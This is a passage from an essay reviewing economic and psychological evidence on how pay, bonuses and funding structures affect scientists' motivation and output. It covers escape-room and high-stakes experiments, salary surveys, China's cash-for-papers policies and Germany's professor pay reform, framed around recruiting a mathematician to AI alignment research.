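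Ederer and Manso also found that people explored less when they could lose the stand halfway through because of low early profits. Promising them a payment if they lost it restored some of the exploration. The mathematician could face a similar threat if the foundation reviews her progress after a year, because a year spent on an approach that doesn't work looks much like a year of idleness. But participants in the experiment knew a better strategy might be only a few rounds away, whereas she may work on alignment for three years without finding out whether her approach was any good. In that case, even a reward for late success would encourage her to choose problems she can finish by the deadline.

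### Teams in an escape room

Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, studied customers of a company in Munich that runs escape games. In these games, a team has an hour to get out of a room or defuse a pretend bomb by finding and combining clues to solve difficult puzzles. Each team paid between 79 and 119 euros, so the customers presumably wanted to play. They didn't know they were in an experiment.

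On randomly chosen days, staff offered teams 50 euros, or about 10 euros a person, if they finished within 45 minutes. Of the 249 teams offered the bonus, 26% finished in that time, compared with 10% of the 238 teams not offered it. Teams offered the bonus were also more likely to finish within the full hour (77% against 67%).

The 45-minute target might have motivated people even without the money, so the researchers told other teams that 45 minutes was a very good result but didn't offer them a bonus. They offered another group the bonus for finishing within the usual hour. They concluded from these comparisons that the money had caused the improvement.

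If the bonus had displaced the customers' own wish to escape, teams that missed the 45-minute limit should have slowed down, because they could no longer earn it. In the last 15 minutes, however, they finished at about the same rate as unpaid teams that were still playing. This is a fairly demanding test, because the bonus had led more of the fast teams to finish early, leaving slower teams behind. But these teams could still win the game, and 15 minutes gave them little time to lose interest.

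The researchers repeated the experiment with 268 teams of students they had recruited and paid to take part. The students hadn't chosen the activity and were probably less keen on it. The bonus again more than doubled the share of teams that finished within 45 minutes, so its effect on speed didn't seem to depend much on how motivated people were to begin with.

A team that was stuck could ask staff for up to five hints without losing its right to the bonus. The researchers treated hints as a sign that a team had given up looking for its own solution. The bonus didn't significantly change how many hints customers took, but students took more when they could earn money. The students' weaker interest may not be the reason, because they also differed from the customers in age and, unlike them, hadn't chosen their teammates. If weaker interest is the reason, paying for speed is riskier with people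 who join a field mainly for the money, because they have less reason of their own to keep looking for an original answer.

This is strong evidence against the general claim that bonuses impair work that requires thought, but weaker evidence about research. Every puzzle in the room was designed so that a team could solve it within the hour, whereas an alignment researcher doesn't know whether her problem has a solution. The bonus also worked better for customer teams with an experienced member, perhaps because those teams knew what kind of effort would help, which few people know in a young field.

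### Very high stakes

A 10-euro bonus is unlikely to make anyone nervous. Dan Ariely, Uri Gneezy, George Loewenstein and Nina Mazar tested much larger sums in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). They could afford to because they ran their main experiment in rural India, where 87 people played six games that required memory, creativity or motor skill. The most a participant could earn per game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. An average person in rural India spent a little under 500 rupees a month, so someone in the top group who did very well at all six games would have earned nearly five months' spending.

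People playing for 4 or 40 rupees did about equally well. Those playing for 400 did worse, earning about a fifth of the money available to them, compared with more than a third in the other groups. Each group had only about 30 people, and the games were new to them, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In a second experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students could earn up to 30 or 300 dollars on each of two tasks. When offered the larger sum, they did better at pressing two keys in turn but worse at finding pairs of numbers that added up to ten. In a third experiment, students in Chicago solved fewer anagrams in front of others than in private.

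Psychologists call this choking under pressure. People who badly want to do well may worry about the result when they need to concentrate on the task, or start to monitor movements they normally make without thinking. Tasks that take only simple effort, such as pressing keys, don't suffer in the same way. Choking therefore explains why the same 300 dollars helped with one task and hurt the other, which a general loss of interest would not explain.

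Choking and loss of interest can both lead to bad work. People who choke care too much about the outcome, but they keep trying and should recover once nothing depends on the next answer. People who have lost interest in the task put in less effort and may not return to it when the pay stops. An employer who sees only the bad work can't tell which has happened. Lowering the stakes would help someone who chokes but might leave someone who has lost interest with no reason to continue.

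It is hard to say how far choking applies to research. The participants in India had a few minutes per game and couldn't try again the next day, whereas a mathematician who makes a mistake because she is anxious can find it later. But five million dollars would be 25 years' pay for a mathematician who earns 200,000 dollars a year, which is far more relative to income than anyone in these experiments could win. If she would receive it only for a proof by a fixed date, she might spend the last months worrying about the money, or persuade herself that a flawed argument was sound.

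If the money is hers regardless of results, she should not choke under the pressure of earning it, as participants did in Ariely and colleagues' experiment in India. She could still feel pressure to deserve the money, especially if the foundation has announced the sum and her colleagues are waiting for results. The anagram experiment suggests that an audience alone can harm performance, but it lasted minutes, and she would have years to get used to being watched. A guaranteed sum also would not push her towards safe problems or quick papers, as pay per result can.

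Loss of interest is harder to rule out, because she might still come to see the money as her reason for working on alignment. None of these experiments tested this possibility with a guaranteed sum of this size. The foundation could also bring back the high stakes by accident if it guaranteed three years' pay but let her know that renewal depended on a breakthrough. Renewal would then be a very large bonus for getting that result.

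## Surveys and wage data on what researchers want

Hardly any participants in the experiments on payment did research for a living. Job offers and surveys show more directly what scientists want, but they are weaker evidence of how a pay rise would affect scientists' interest in their work.

### What scientists give up in order to publish

Some companies let their scientists publish results, while others keep them secret. If scientists value publishing, the companies that allow it should be able to hire them for less. This discount may not show up in ordinary pay data, because the best scientists may earn the most and also work where they can publish.

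The economist Scott Stern avoided this problem in 2004 by studying postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers before accepting one. He compared each offer only with the same biologist's other offers.

| | Offers that allow publishing | Offers that forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong biologist | $110,000 and $110,000 | $120,000 |
| Weaker biologist | $70,000 | $80,000 and $80,000 |
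| Average of all offers | about $96,700 | about $93,300 |

Each biologist would earn $10,000 less in a job that allows publishing. But offers that allow it are about $3,300 higher on average, because more of them go to the strong biologist. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that scientists get paid extra to publish.

Stern found that, among offers to the same biologist, jobs that allowed more scientific activity paid less. This held when he excluded academic jobs, but only when he compared offers to the same person. That comparison removes differences in ability if all the employers judged the biologist alike, but it doesn't remove other differences between the jobs. For example, a company that forbids publishing may also expect longer hours, and part of its higher salary may compensate for those.

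Economists say that scientists who accept such a discount have a "taste for science", meaning that they value choosing problems, publishing and peer recognition. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 science and engineering PhD students to see how well this taste predicts a preference for a university career over one in industry. They noted that earlier work had paid little attention to how much the taste varies among scientists.

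An average discount doesn't show how much scientists differ in the value they place on publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in several industrial research jobs. The jobs differed only in how much the company let its scientists publish, so the gap between a person's answers is the price she puts on publishing. These prices varied widely, and some scientists seemed to consider publishing a burden.

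The later version of this work, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), covers more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay.

Candidates from top-tier institutions, and those who thought themselves highly able, wanted more extra pay to give up publishing than other candidates did. They also wanted higher pay from employers that allowed it. Suppose a leading candidate asks for $120,000 if she can publish and $150,000 if she can't, while an average candidate asks for $90,000 either way. Allowing publication saves the company $30,000 on the leading candidate, but she still costs $30,000 more than the average one. Offering freedom therefore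 probably won't let an employer hire the best scientists cheaply.

These salaries were hypothetical, and a candidate who says she would never give up publishing might reconsider if she had a real offer. Data on actual earnings avoid this problem, but they again require the difficult comparison of different people. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (Balsmeier and Pellens, 2014) compared 486 academic scientists in Belgium with 759 in industry. The academics earned 28% less, and the gap shrank to 13% after adjustment for differences in personal characteristics and in who chooses each kind of career.

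So more than half of the original gap reflected differences between the people rather than pay that academics give up for freedom. The remaining 13% is not all pay given up for freedom either, because university and company jobs differ in many other ways. Balsmeier and Pellens also assumed that an academic who left would join an average company. The gap could be smaller still for an academic who chose a company that offered more freedom at lower pay.

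The gap also depended on the kind of work. Academics who spent more of their time on research had less to gain by moving to industry, while those who spent more on development, which turns research into products and processes, had more to gain.

### Why a taste for science is not crowding out

The wage data do not show that money would reduce scientists' motivation, although people sometimes cite scientists' willingness to work for less as evidence that it would. That willingness reflects a taste for science, meaning what a researcher will give up to get a job she likes, which is different from losing motivation when someone pays her more for it, as crowding out predicts.

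Suppose a mathematician earns $120,000 at a university where she chooses her own problems, and she refuses a company's offer of $180,000 to work on problems it chooses. If the jobs are otherwise alike, the freedom to choose her problems is worth at least $60,000 a year to her. The university then raises her salary to $180,000 and leaves her work unchanged. Crowding out would mean that the raise makes her enjoy her problems less, but her refusal of the company's offer is no evidence that this will happen. She may be just as interested in them as before.

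Conversely, someone with a weak taste for science can still be vulnerable to crowding out. A colleague who cares little about freedom might take the company's job at once, become fascinated by one of its problems, and lose that fascination when the company starts paying a bonus for each theorem.

The difference can be put in symbols. If *w* is her university salary and *F* is the yearly value she puts on freedom, she turns down the company's salary *c* whenever

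*w* + *F* > *c*

Studies like Stern's and Sauermann and Roach's are attempts to estimate *F*. If higher pay crowded out her wish for freedom, *F* would fall as *w* rose. An estimate of *F* at one salary, however large, can't show whether this happens. *F* also doesn't measure how much she enjoys a particular problem. That enjoyment could fall while her wish to choose her own problems stayed the same.

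Testing for crowding out would require measuring the same scientists before and after a pay rise. Even then, the answers could mislead, because people who become richer often spend more on things they like. A scientist might put a higher price on freedom after a pay rise even if she had lost some interest in the work.

A taste for science is also not the same as intrinsic motivation. Sauermann and Roach point out that scientists may want to publish because publications advance their careers or help them get funding. A postdoc might accept $15,000 less in order to publish because she expects the papers to get her a better-paid job later. This should matter to employers, because once the papers have improved her job prospects, she has more reason to demand higher pay or leave than a scientist who values openness for its own sake.

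Suppose the mathematician turns down an offer of five million dollars to work on alignment, under a contract that lets the foundation choose her problems. She may value her freedom more than the money. The same could be true of a researcher who refuses a very large offer from an AI company. The foundation could test this by offering the mathematician the same amount again and letting her choose her problems. If she accepts, the obstacle was the loss of freedom, not the money.

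### Whether scientists who want money produce less

If caring about money made scientists less creative, those who say that salary matters to them should produce less. Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, looked for this pattern among 1,707 people with PhDs who did research, development or design work in American companies. They used data from two rounds of a National Science Foundation survey. In 2001, respondents rated how important seven features of a job were to them, from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important). In 2003, they reported how many US patent applications had named them as an inventor over the previous five years.

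| Feature of the job | Average importance | Link with patent applications | Link with hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 | More (combined with independence) | More |
| Independence | 3.56 | More (combined with challenge) | None |
| Salary | 3.49 | More | None |
| Advancement | 3.42 | None | None |
| Job security | 3.40 | None overall; fewer in research | None |
| Responsibility | 3.35 | Fewer | More |
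| Contribution to society | 3.25 | None | None |

("None" in the table means that chance could easily explain any link.)

Scientists who put one standard deviation more weight on challenge and independence had 19% more patent applications, while those who put one standard deviation more weight on salary had 16% more. These estimates control for the other motives, the field, the type of research and several other differences. Caring about salary was therefore associated with higher output almost as strongly as caring about challenge and independence.

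Scientists who cared more about salary did not care less about challenge, since the correlation between the two ratings was almost exactly zero. This counts against dividing researchers into those who want money and those who love the work. But the result may partly reflect the scale, because most of the scientists gave challenge the top rating, which leaves little room to distinguish those who like hard problems from those who feel compelled to work on them.

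Sauermann and Cohen found that allowing for hours worked barely changed the link between patent applications and scientists' ratings of either challenge or salary. They estimate that someone who worked 59 hours a week would have 87% more patent applications than someone who worked 40. But a scientist who rated challenge one point higher worked only about 1.2 hours more a week, and those who rated salary higher didn't work reliably longer.

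Something other than time at work must explain the link between scientists' motives and their patents. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that scientists who like a challenge may choose more significant projects or think about them more creatively, but they did not measure either directly. The employer may explain part of the link for salary. Among scientists at the same company, the link between the salary motive and patents was only about half as strong, perhaps because people who want money join companies that reward patents. The links for challenge and independence weakened much less.

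The timing of the survey makes it harder to tell cause from effect. The patent applications covered the five years up to 2003, so many came before the scientists rated their motives in 2001. Success might have made them value challenge more. Sauermann and Cohen checked whether scientists with more patents later changed their ratings and found no sign that they did, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

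A larger limitation is that these measures can't show whether pay reduces intrinsic motivation, as Sauermann and Cohen acknowledge. The survey asked how much researchers wanted money but didn't record whether they were offered bonuses or other incentives. The results do weaken the common worry that anyone attracted by a large offer must be a worse researcher. A foundation that rejected every applicant who asked about the salary might turn away some of its most productive candidates.

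Scientists' wish to contribute to society had no clear link with their patent counts. Patents are a poor test of this motive, because a scientist who wants to help others may choose work that no company would patent. Alignment recruits people on moral grounds, but most of its research would not appear in a patent count.

### Pay and enjoyment in open-source software

Researchers can compare paid and unpaid people doing similar work in open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Volunteers wrote much of this code, though companies now pay some of the contributors. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines 41 studies of these contributors and of people in related projects, such as prize contests and citizen science, to test three predictions of crowding theory.

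People who were paid or who wanted money tended to enjoy the work more, whereas they should enjoy it less if money displaces enjoyment. Across 11 samples with 2,560 people, the average correlation between enjoyment and money was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. This is a modest link, with each accounting for about 4% of the variation in the other.

Enjoyment should also predict effort less well where money is available. The correlations fit this prediction: 0.10 where there were rewards and 0.51 where there were none. But three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article, so something peculiar to that article could explain the difference. Omidmand and Nosratabadi therefore don't count the test as valid. This is reasonable, though it was the only one of the three tests that pointed towards crowding out. Even a valid version would not have settled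 the matter because, as in Cerasoli and colleagues' review, the link could weaken without anyone losing interest.

Their remaining test rests on the idea that people see money as controlling in some settings and supportive in others. If so, the link between money and effort should vary more across studies than the link between enjoyment and effort, but it varied less. This result adds little, because both estimates of variation were very uncertain and differences in measurement can also make results vary across studies.

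Omidmand and Nosratabadi find no sign of crowding out in the data, but add that the data can't rule it out within a person. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, and companies may hire the volunteers who already enjoy the work most, which could hide a loss of interest.

| | Enjoyment before anyone is paid (out of 10) | Enjoyment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Five volunteers whom a company hires | 9 | 7 |
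| Five volunteers who stay unpaid | 5 | 5 |

A survey taken afterwards would find that paid contributors enjoy the work more than unpaid ones, even though everyone who was hired lost two points of enjoyment. To detect this drop, researchers would have to follow the same people from before they were paid until after. Omidmand and Nosratabadi recommend doing so when companies hire volunteers.

The positive correlation is weak evidence about how any one person's motivation changes, but it is useful to an employer because it suggests that paid contributors are not generally people who dislike the work and do it only for the money. This may not hold as well for alignment, since a very large offer might attract different people than an ordinary programming salary does.

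Effort also correlated with money, at 0.34 for actual payment but only 0.17 for expecting or wanting it. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that pay helps mainly by giving contributors time, since an employer sets aside working hours that a volunteer would have to find in the evenings. Their analysis covers the amount of work, not its quality. The mathematician already has a salary, so a foundation would add to her research time mainly by freeing her from teaching and committees, which would cost far less than five million dollars.

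Another result suggests that surveys in general can mislead, because what people intend to do may differ from what they do. Enjoyment, attachment to the community and the wish to help had an average correlation of 0.49 with people's intention to go on contributing, but only 0.21 with the effort they put in. For money, reputation and career, the correlations were much closer, at 0.32 with intention and 0.28 with effort. The contrast depends partly on one unusually high correlation from a dissertation, so it may be smaller than it looks. Still, the foundation shouldn't rely on the mathematician's word that she loves alignment and will keep working on it after her contract ends.

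### How few of these scientists are exceptional

Almost none of this evidence comes from researchers to whom a foundation might offer five million dollars. Stern's biologists were postdocs, and Roach and Sauermann surveyed students who had not finished their PhDs. Some have probably since become leading scientists, but they answered before they had a reputation to protect or decades of their own work to abandon. Many also needed a first permanent job, whereas an established mathematician already has one.

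The Belgian data include older scientists, but Balsmeier and Pellens reasonably removed the 16 people who reported earning more than 200,000 euros a year, because there were too few scientists to compare them with. Their 13% gap therefore describes ordinary careers and leaves out the best-paid people, some of whom would be the targets of a large offer. Omidmand and Nosratabadi's samples cover contributors in general, not the best programmers specifically.

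Sauermann and Cohen's survey comes closest to including an identifiable elite. Of their 1,707 scientists, 39 (2.3%) reported more than 20 patent applications in five years. Excluding these 39 made the links between patents and both motives about a third weaker, though still reliable. The quality of a scientist's PhD programme predicted patents only after this exclusion. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that the usual measures of ability may work for most scientists but not for the extremely productive. Thirty-nine people are too few to show what motivates such scientists, and someone who files many patents for a company may have little in common with a leading mathematician.

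The best available evidence is therefore the difference between stronger and weaker PhD candidates. If the same pattern holds among established researchers, the leading ones will want more money and more freedom than others do, and a foundation that offers only one will lose some of the people it wants most. But a candidate from a top department is still a long way from the top of her field, and nobody has measured how much pay researchers at that level would give up to choose their own problems.

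## What happened when scientists were paid or funded differently

Governments, universities and foundations sometimes change how they pay scientists, which lets economists compare what the scientists publish before and after. This evidence covers real research over several years, which no laboratory experiment does. But it consists almost entirely of counts of papers and citations, which don't directly measure scientists' interest in their work. A scientist can publish more while enjoying her work less, and a drop in her output can mean that she has taken up something harder.

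### Pay for publications

In 2008 the Danish political scientists Lotte Bøgh Andersen and Thomas Pallesen tested Frey's claim that a payment does more good when people find it supportive than when they find it controlling. They studied 162 Danish research institutions, both government institutes and parts of universities, after financial incentives to publish were introduced. The incentives increased publications more at institutions where staff considered them more supportive.

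Frey's theory predicts this pattern, but the price effect could also produce it, and the study can detect only a change in output, not a change in interest. Researchers who trust their department to pay the bonus fairly have a stronger financial reason to write papers than those who expect the head of department to reward favourites. Staff may also call a scheme supportive because it has already paid them well. The opinions came from 67 union representatives, some of whom answered for more than one unit, so they may not match what individual researchers felt.

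Denmark later began to distribute part of its university funding according to publication counts. Research on that system found no evidence that it had changed what motivates Danish researchers, but they may have become less intrinsically motivated in their current jobs. They still wanted interesting work but may have found less of it in their posts. An employer could repair that damage by changing the job, but repair would be harder if the researchers had stopped caring about interesting work.

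Bonuses can also lead scientists to submit more papers without writing better ones. In *Changing Incentives to Publish*, Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011) studied the articles that scientists in 30 countries submitted to the journal *Science* between 2000 and 2009. Eleven of these countries introduced a policy to encourage publication during that time. The estimates below adjust for lasting differences between countries, the general rise in submissions and each country's spending on university research.

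| What the policy tied to publications | Countries | Change in submissions | Change in papers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for each paper | China, South Korea, Turkey | +46% | −2% (could be chance) |
| Salary and promotion | Germany, Spain | +12% | +34% |
| University funding | Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, New Zealand, Norway | +24% | +21% (could be chance) |

Franzoni and colleagues' data are too imprecise to support the conclusion of The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011) that, at least for *Science*, long-term career rewards seem to work better than quick cash. The standard error for cash and published papers is so large that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 46% fall to a 77% rise, a range that includes the 34% rise for career rewards. Turkey had its cash scheme for only the last two years of the period,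 and the career group has only two countries.

The rise in submissions is much more certain, and it doesn't require anyone to have lost interest. Suppose that a paper in *Science* is worth *V* to its author, a bonus adds *b*, the chance of acceptance is *p*, and submitting costs *c* in time and delay. She should submit whenever

*p*(*V* + *b*) ≥ *c*

If publication is worth $20,000 to an author (*V*) and submission costs $400 (*c*), it is worth submitting any paper with at least a 2% chance of acceptance. A $20,000 bonus for publishing lowers that threshold to 1%. Authors will then also submit papers with a 1% to 2% chance, and the journal will reject nearly all of them. The acceptance rate falls even though every paper is as good as it would have been without the bonus.

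Acceptance rates fell by about a third in the countries that paid cash. When Franzoni and colleagues also allowed for international collaboration and each country's share of the journal's editors, the estimated fall was about a quarter and could have been due to chance. They acknowledge they can't establish what caused these changes or how individual scientists responded. The additional submissions could have come from more people submitting once or from the same people submitting repeatedly.

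### Cash rewards in China

Rewards were far larger at Chinese universities than in the other countries. For *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities, dating from 1999 to 2016. The physics department at Nanjing University had started the practice around 1990, paying $25 for each paper in a journal covered by the Web of Science, an international citation index. By 2016, a paper in *Nature* or *Science* earned its first author an average of almost $44,000, and the highest offer in the sample was $165,000. Professors' average salary was about $8,600 a year, adjusted for the cost of living.

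These are among the largest rewards, relative to income, that scientists have received for individual papers. But a large reward for an outstanding paper doesn't necessarily make it worthwhile to attempt one. The bonus for a paper in *Nature* was more than 40 times the average of $984 for one in *PLOS One*, a journal that universities ranked much lower. If a chemist can write one *PLOS One* paper a month, or spend two years on a project that might end up in *Nature*, the 24 routine papers would earn her $23,616. To match that on average, the ambitious project would need a 54% chance of success, which hardly any project has.

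In the best-known case in China, a professor named Gao at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single journal, each reporting new crystal structures, and received more than half of the cash rewards that the university paid between 2004 and 2009. Quan and colleagues call this goal displacement, in which people pursue a measure of success at the expense of the goal it was meant to represent. It is easy to confuse with crowding out because both can lead to worse research, but goal displacement doesn't require a loss of interest in the work. Gao may have enjoyed studying crystals as much as ever. The rewards made it profitable to keep reporting new structures, and this ordinary price effect is enough to explain why he did.

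Cash also gave scientists a reason to cheat. Quan and colleagues cite reports of plagiarised, fabricated and ghostwritten papers, and of researchers who sold places on author lists. They also found that journals published 1,234 corrections to papers by Chinese authors in 2016, compared with 2 in 1996. The number of Chinese papers also grew enormously, though not nearly as fast. However, corrections are weak evidence of fraud, because honest authors also correct their mistakes.

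Quan and colleagues nevertheless consider the policy successful because China's output in the indexed journals grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013. But spending on research and development grew about 33-fold over the same period, and they did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. Output might have grown almost as fast without the bonuses.

Some universities tried to fix the problem by changing what they paid for. Zhejiang University raised its reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* from $6,000 in 2002 to $45,000 in 2015 and stopped paying for papers in many lesser journals. Scientists could no longer profit from routine papers, but they would probably never win the reward that remained. In February 2020, the Chinese ministries of education and science went further and told universities to stop rewarding individuals directly for papers in indexed journals.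 Crowding out predicts that scientists who lost their bonuses would publish less than they did before the bonuses began. This is hard to test because the ministries changed the rules on hiring and promotion at the same time, and the pandemic was already disrupting research.

Nautilus' *Fame Is Fortune in Sino Science* reports that 12 of 17 survey respondents opposed cash rewards based on the journal's title. That sample is too small to represent Chinese scientists, and a scientist can find a bonus scheme unfair without losing interest in the work.

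### Performance pay for German professors

A pay reform in Germany let researchers separate changes in how hard people work from changes in who takes the job. Professors' pay used to rise automatically with age. The reform replaced this with a flat basic wage plus bonuses. A professor can earn a bonus for her performance, or negotiate one with a university that wants to hire or keep her. Bonuses can more than double her monthly wage, though according to Inside Higher Ed they average just over a quarter of an academic's salary.

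The new rules applied to every professor appointed after the reform, so Ytsma (2022), in *Effort and Selection Effects of Performance Pay in Knowledge Creation*, could compare professors who got their first tenured post just before it, and started on the old pay, with those who got theirs just after, and started on the new pay. If the timing was a matter of luck, the two groups should have developed in the same way without the difference in pay.

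| Papers per year | Before the reform | After the reform | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenured post just before the reform | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 |
| First tenured post just after the reform | 1.9 | 2.4 | +0.5 |

The second group's output would have risen by 0.2 papers a year anyway, as the first group's did, so the new pay accounts for the remaining 0.3. Nobody in the second group chose the new scheme, so a preference for performance pay can't explain the gap. Ytsma found no sign that the groups' output had been diverging before the reform or that better academics had waited for it.

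The real increase in publications was between 14% and 18%, or nearly one extra paper every three years. The average quality of the papers, measured by citations and journal standing, fell by 9% to 10%. The prospect of negotiating a better offer made professors publish more, and bonuses for performance on the job had no further effect.

Average quality can fall without anyone's best work suffering. If a professor writes ten papers with 30 citations each and then adds two with 5 citations each, her average falls to about 26, although the first ten are unchanged. Something like this happened among the least productive academics, who increased their output most, and among the most productive, who wrote more papers but no more of the highest quality. But academics in the middle wrote no more papers than before, and fewer of their papers were good.

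Ytsma studied selection by looking at professors who already had tenure when the reform took effect. They could keep the old pay or switch by changing jobs or renegotiating their contracts. Switching was less attractive to older professors because pay under the old scheme rose with age. More productive professors were more likely to switch, and productivity affected the choice less among older professors, as expected if people were responding to the money. Performance pay therefore attracted better researchers, at least by the usual measures.

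But these people were already professors. According to Inside Higher Ed, an earlier paper by Ytsma found that the strongest departments hired more of the productive researchers after the reform, and weaker departments lost them. A university that offers bonuses may therefore get better staff partly by taking researchers from other universities. The same could happen in alignment if a foundation's large offers mostly moved people who were already working on it.

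Ytsma's results also conflict with those of Franzoni and colleagues, who found that career rewards in Germany and Spain led to more papers in *Science*, one of the world's most selective journals. Ytsma found no increase in the best German work. Her study deserves more weight because it follows individual academics and compares them with colleagues in the same country. National totals could have risen for other reasons, such as the extra money Germany began giving to selected universities in the middle of the decade.

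The results of the reform don't show whether professors lost interest in their subjects. Ytsma explains the drop in quality without assuming that they did. Universities can count papers more accurately than they can judge them, so a professor who dislikes risk will put more effort into quantity. Crowding out could also have reduced quality, but publication records would look the same either way. The new pay also never stopped, so there was no later period without it in which to see how much professors would do out of interest alone.

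### Osterloh and Frey's case against performance pay

Margit Osterloh and Bruno Frey have warned that paying academics by results would harm research. In *Ranking Games* (2014), they argue that administrators who can't judge a scholar's ideas instead count her publications and check where they appeared. Scholars then work to improve their counts, and over time a "taste for publication" replaces the taste for science. Osterloh and Frey recommend choosing scholars carefully, training them in the standards of their field, and then leaving them largely alone, with occasional self-evaluations and awards.

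The evidence from China and Germany supports this argument's claim about counting. Gao's crystal papers are an extreme example, and the professors Ytsma studied produced more work of low to medium quality without producing more of the best. The evidence gives less support to the claim about taste, because a professor who still loves difficult problems may write easy papers because they pay. Abolishing the bonus should bring back her old kind of work if she was only following the money, but it won't if her taste has changed.

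Osterloh and Frey might also doubt Ytsma's finding that performance pay attracts better academics, since she measures productivity by publications and citations. A scheme that rewards publications would attract people who are good at publishing. But like Sauermann and Cohen's survey, the finding weakens the fear that money mostly attracts people who can't do research.

Frey and Neckermann (2008), in *Academics Appreciate Awards*, argue that awards suit science better than performance pay because scientific tasks are vague. A university that pays for results must define those results beforehand, while a prize committee can recognise a discovery that nobody had thought to ask for. Awards also help outsiders identify talented scientists, though a prize announced in advance can distort work much as a bonus does.

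### Funding that allows failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to support three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, knowing he would probably lose his funding if it failed. It worked, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for it.

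In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso asked whether scientists would take more of these risks if failure had milder consequences. They compared NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that chooses "people, not projects".

| | Typical NIH grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to five years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
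| What the funder approves | A specific project | A scientist, who can change projects |
| Effect of early failure | Renewal becomes unlikely | The first review is lenient |
| If funding ends | No such provision | Two more years of support while she looks for other money |

According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006. These scientists were already outstanding, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The researchers gave the most weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the HHMI scientists before the HHMI appointments.

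The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the scientists took more risks and weren't simply rising stars. But the number of these poorly cited papers rose by about as much as total output, so any one paper was no more likely to be poorly cited. Better evidence of exploration is that the HHMI scientists took up more novel topics, moved further from their old ones, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

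HHMI did not assign its appointments at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records don't show. The appointment also brought money, prestige and, probably, better students. Any of these could explain part of the gain. The result agrees with Ederer and Manso's lemonade-stand experiment, where people also explored more when early failure cost them little. In that experiment, the researchers could rule out differences in prestige or talent.

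This is the most encouraging evidence in this group for a funder of elite scientists, since these scientists were near the top of their fields and did more of their best work with generous support. But HHMI mainly paid for research and the freedom to direct it. A scientist has no obvious reason to conclude that she works for the money when she gets ten years of laboratory funding, but she might if she were paid five million dollars personally. Azoulay and colleagues measured publications and topics, so they couldn't have detected a loss of interest unless it affected the work.

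### The cost of changing a scientist's topic

HHMI let its scientists choose their own research topics, but a foundation that wants work on alignment needs scientists to study a particular topic, which seems to be expensive. Most NIH money supports projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets some aside for topics it chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used these targeted grants to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual subjects. He found that even a small change of direction requires substantial funding.

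Part of the reason must be that a scientist who changes topic loses much of what she has built up. She has to learn new methods, find new collaborators and compete with people who have a head start. She may also like her old topic better. Myers's data are evidence about which problems scientists choose, but not about their interest in them, because he observed which grants they applied for. An application doesn't show which of these reasons held others back, or whether those who moved enjoyed their new topic.

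A move from prime numbers to alignment is also much larger than the changes Myers studied, which suggests that a grant would have to be very large to persuade the mathematician. Personal income could be more persuasive, because she needs little equipment and can't use a grant to pay off her mortgage. A dollar of research money is probably worth much less to her than a dollar of pay.

Myers found that scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, possibly enough to outweigh the added cost. This offers some reassurance to funders who worry that only scientists without good ideas of their own will take money to work on someone else's topic.

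### Mathematicians after the Fields Medal

The Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, is open only to mathematicians under 40. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared medalists' output before and after winning with that of comparable contenders who had won other major prizes but not the Fields Medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. After that, the medalists published less than the contenders.

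Mathematicians may well slow down after 40 for many reasons, and everyone loses the chance of a Fields Medal at that age, but both of these apply equally to contenders, so neither would explain a difference between the two groups. Luck also affects who wins, since the medal is awarded only every four years and a mathematician born slightly too early may miss her best chance. The medalists could still have differed from the contenders in ways that mattered only later, but their similar records beforehand make this less likely.

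Borjas and Doran found that medalists were much more likely than before to work on unfamiliar topics, and attribute about half of the fall in output to this. As an invented example, suppose a paper takes three months on a familiar topic and six on an unfamiliar one. A contender who stays with familiar topics writes four papers a year. A medalist who spends three months of the year on an unfamiliar topic and nine on familiar ones completes half of an unfamiliar paper and three familiar ones, or three and a half papers a year. If she also takes six weeks from the familiar work for something other than research, her output falls to three, and the unfamiliar work accounts for half of the drop.

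Those six weeks could reflect a loss of interest in mathematics, but medalists could also have spent them on lectures, committees and interviews, which take up much of a famous person's time. Medalists may also feel they have nothing left to prove, and so work less even though they still enjoy mathematics.

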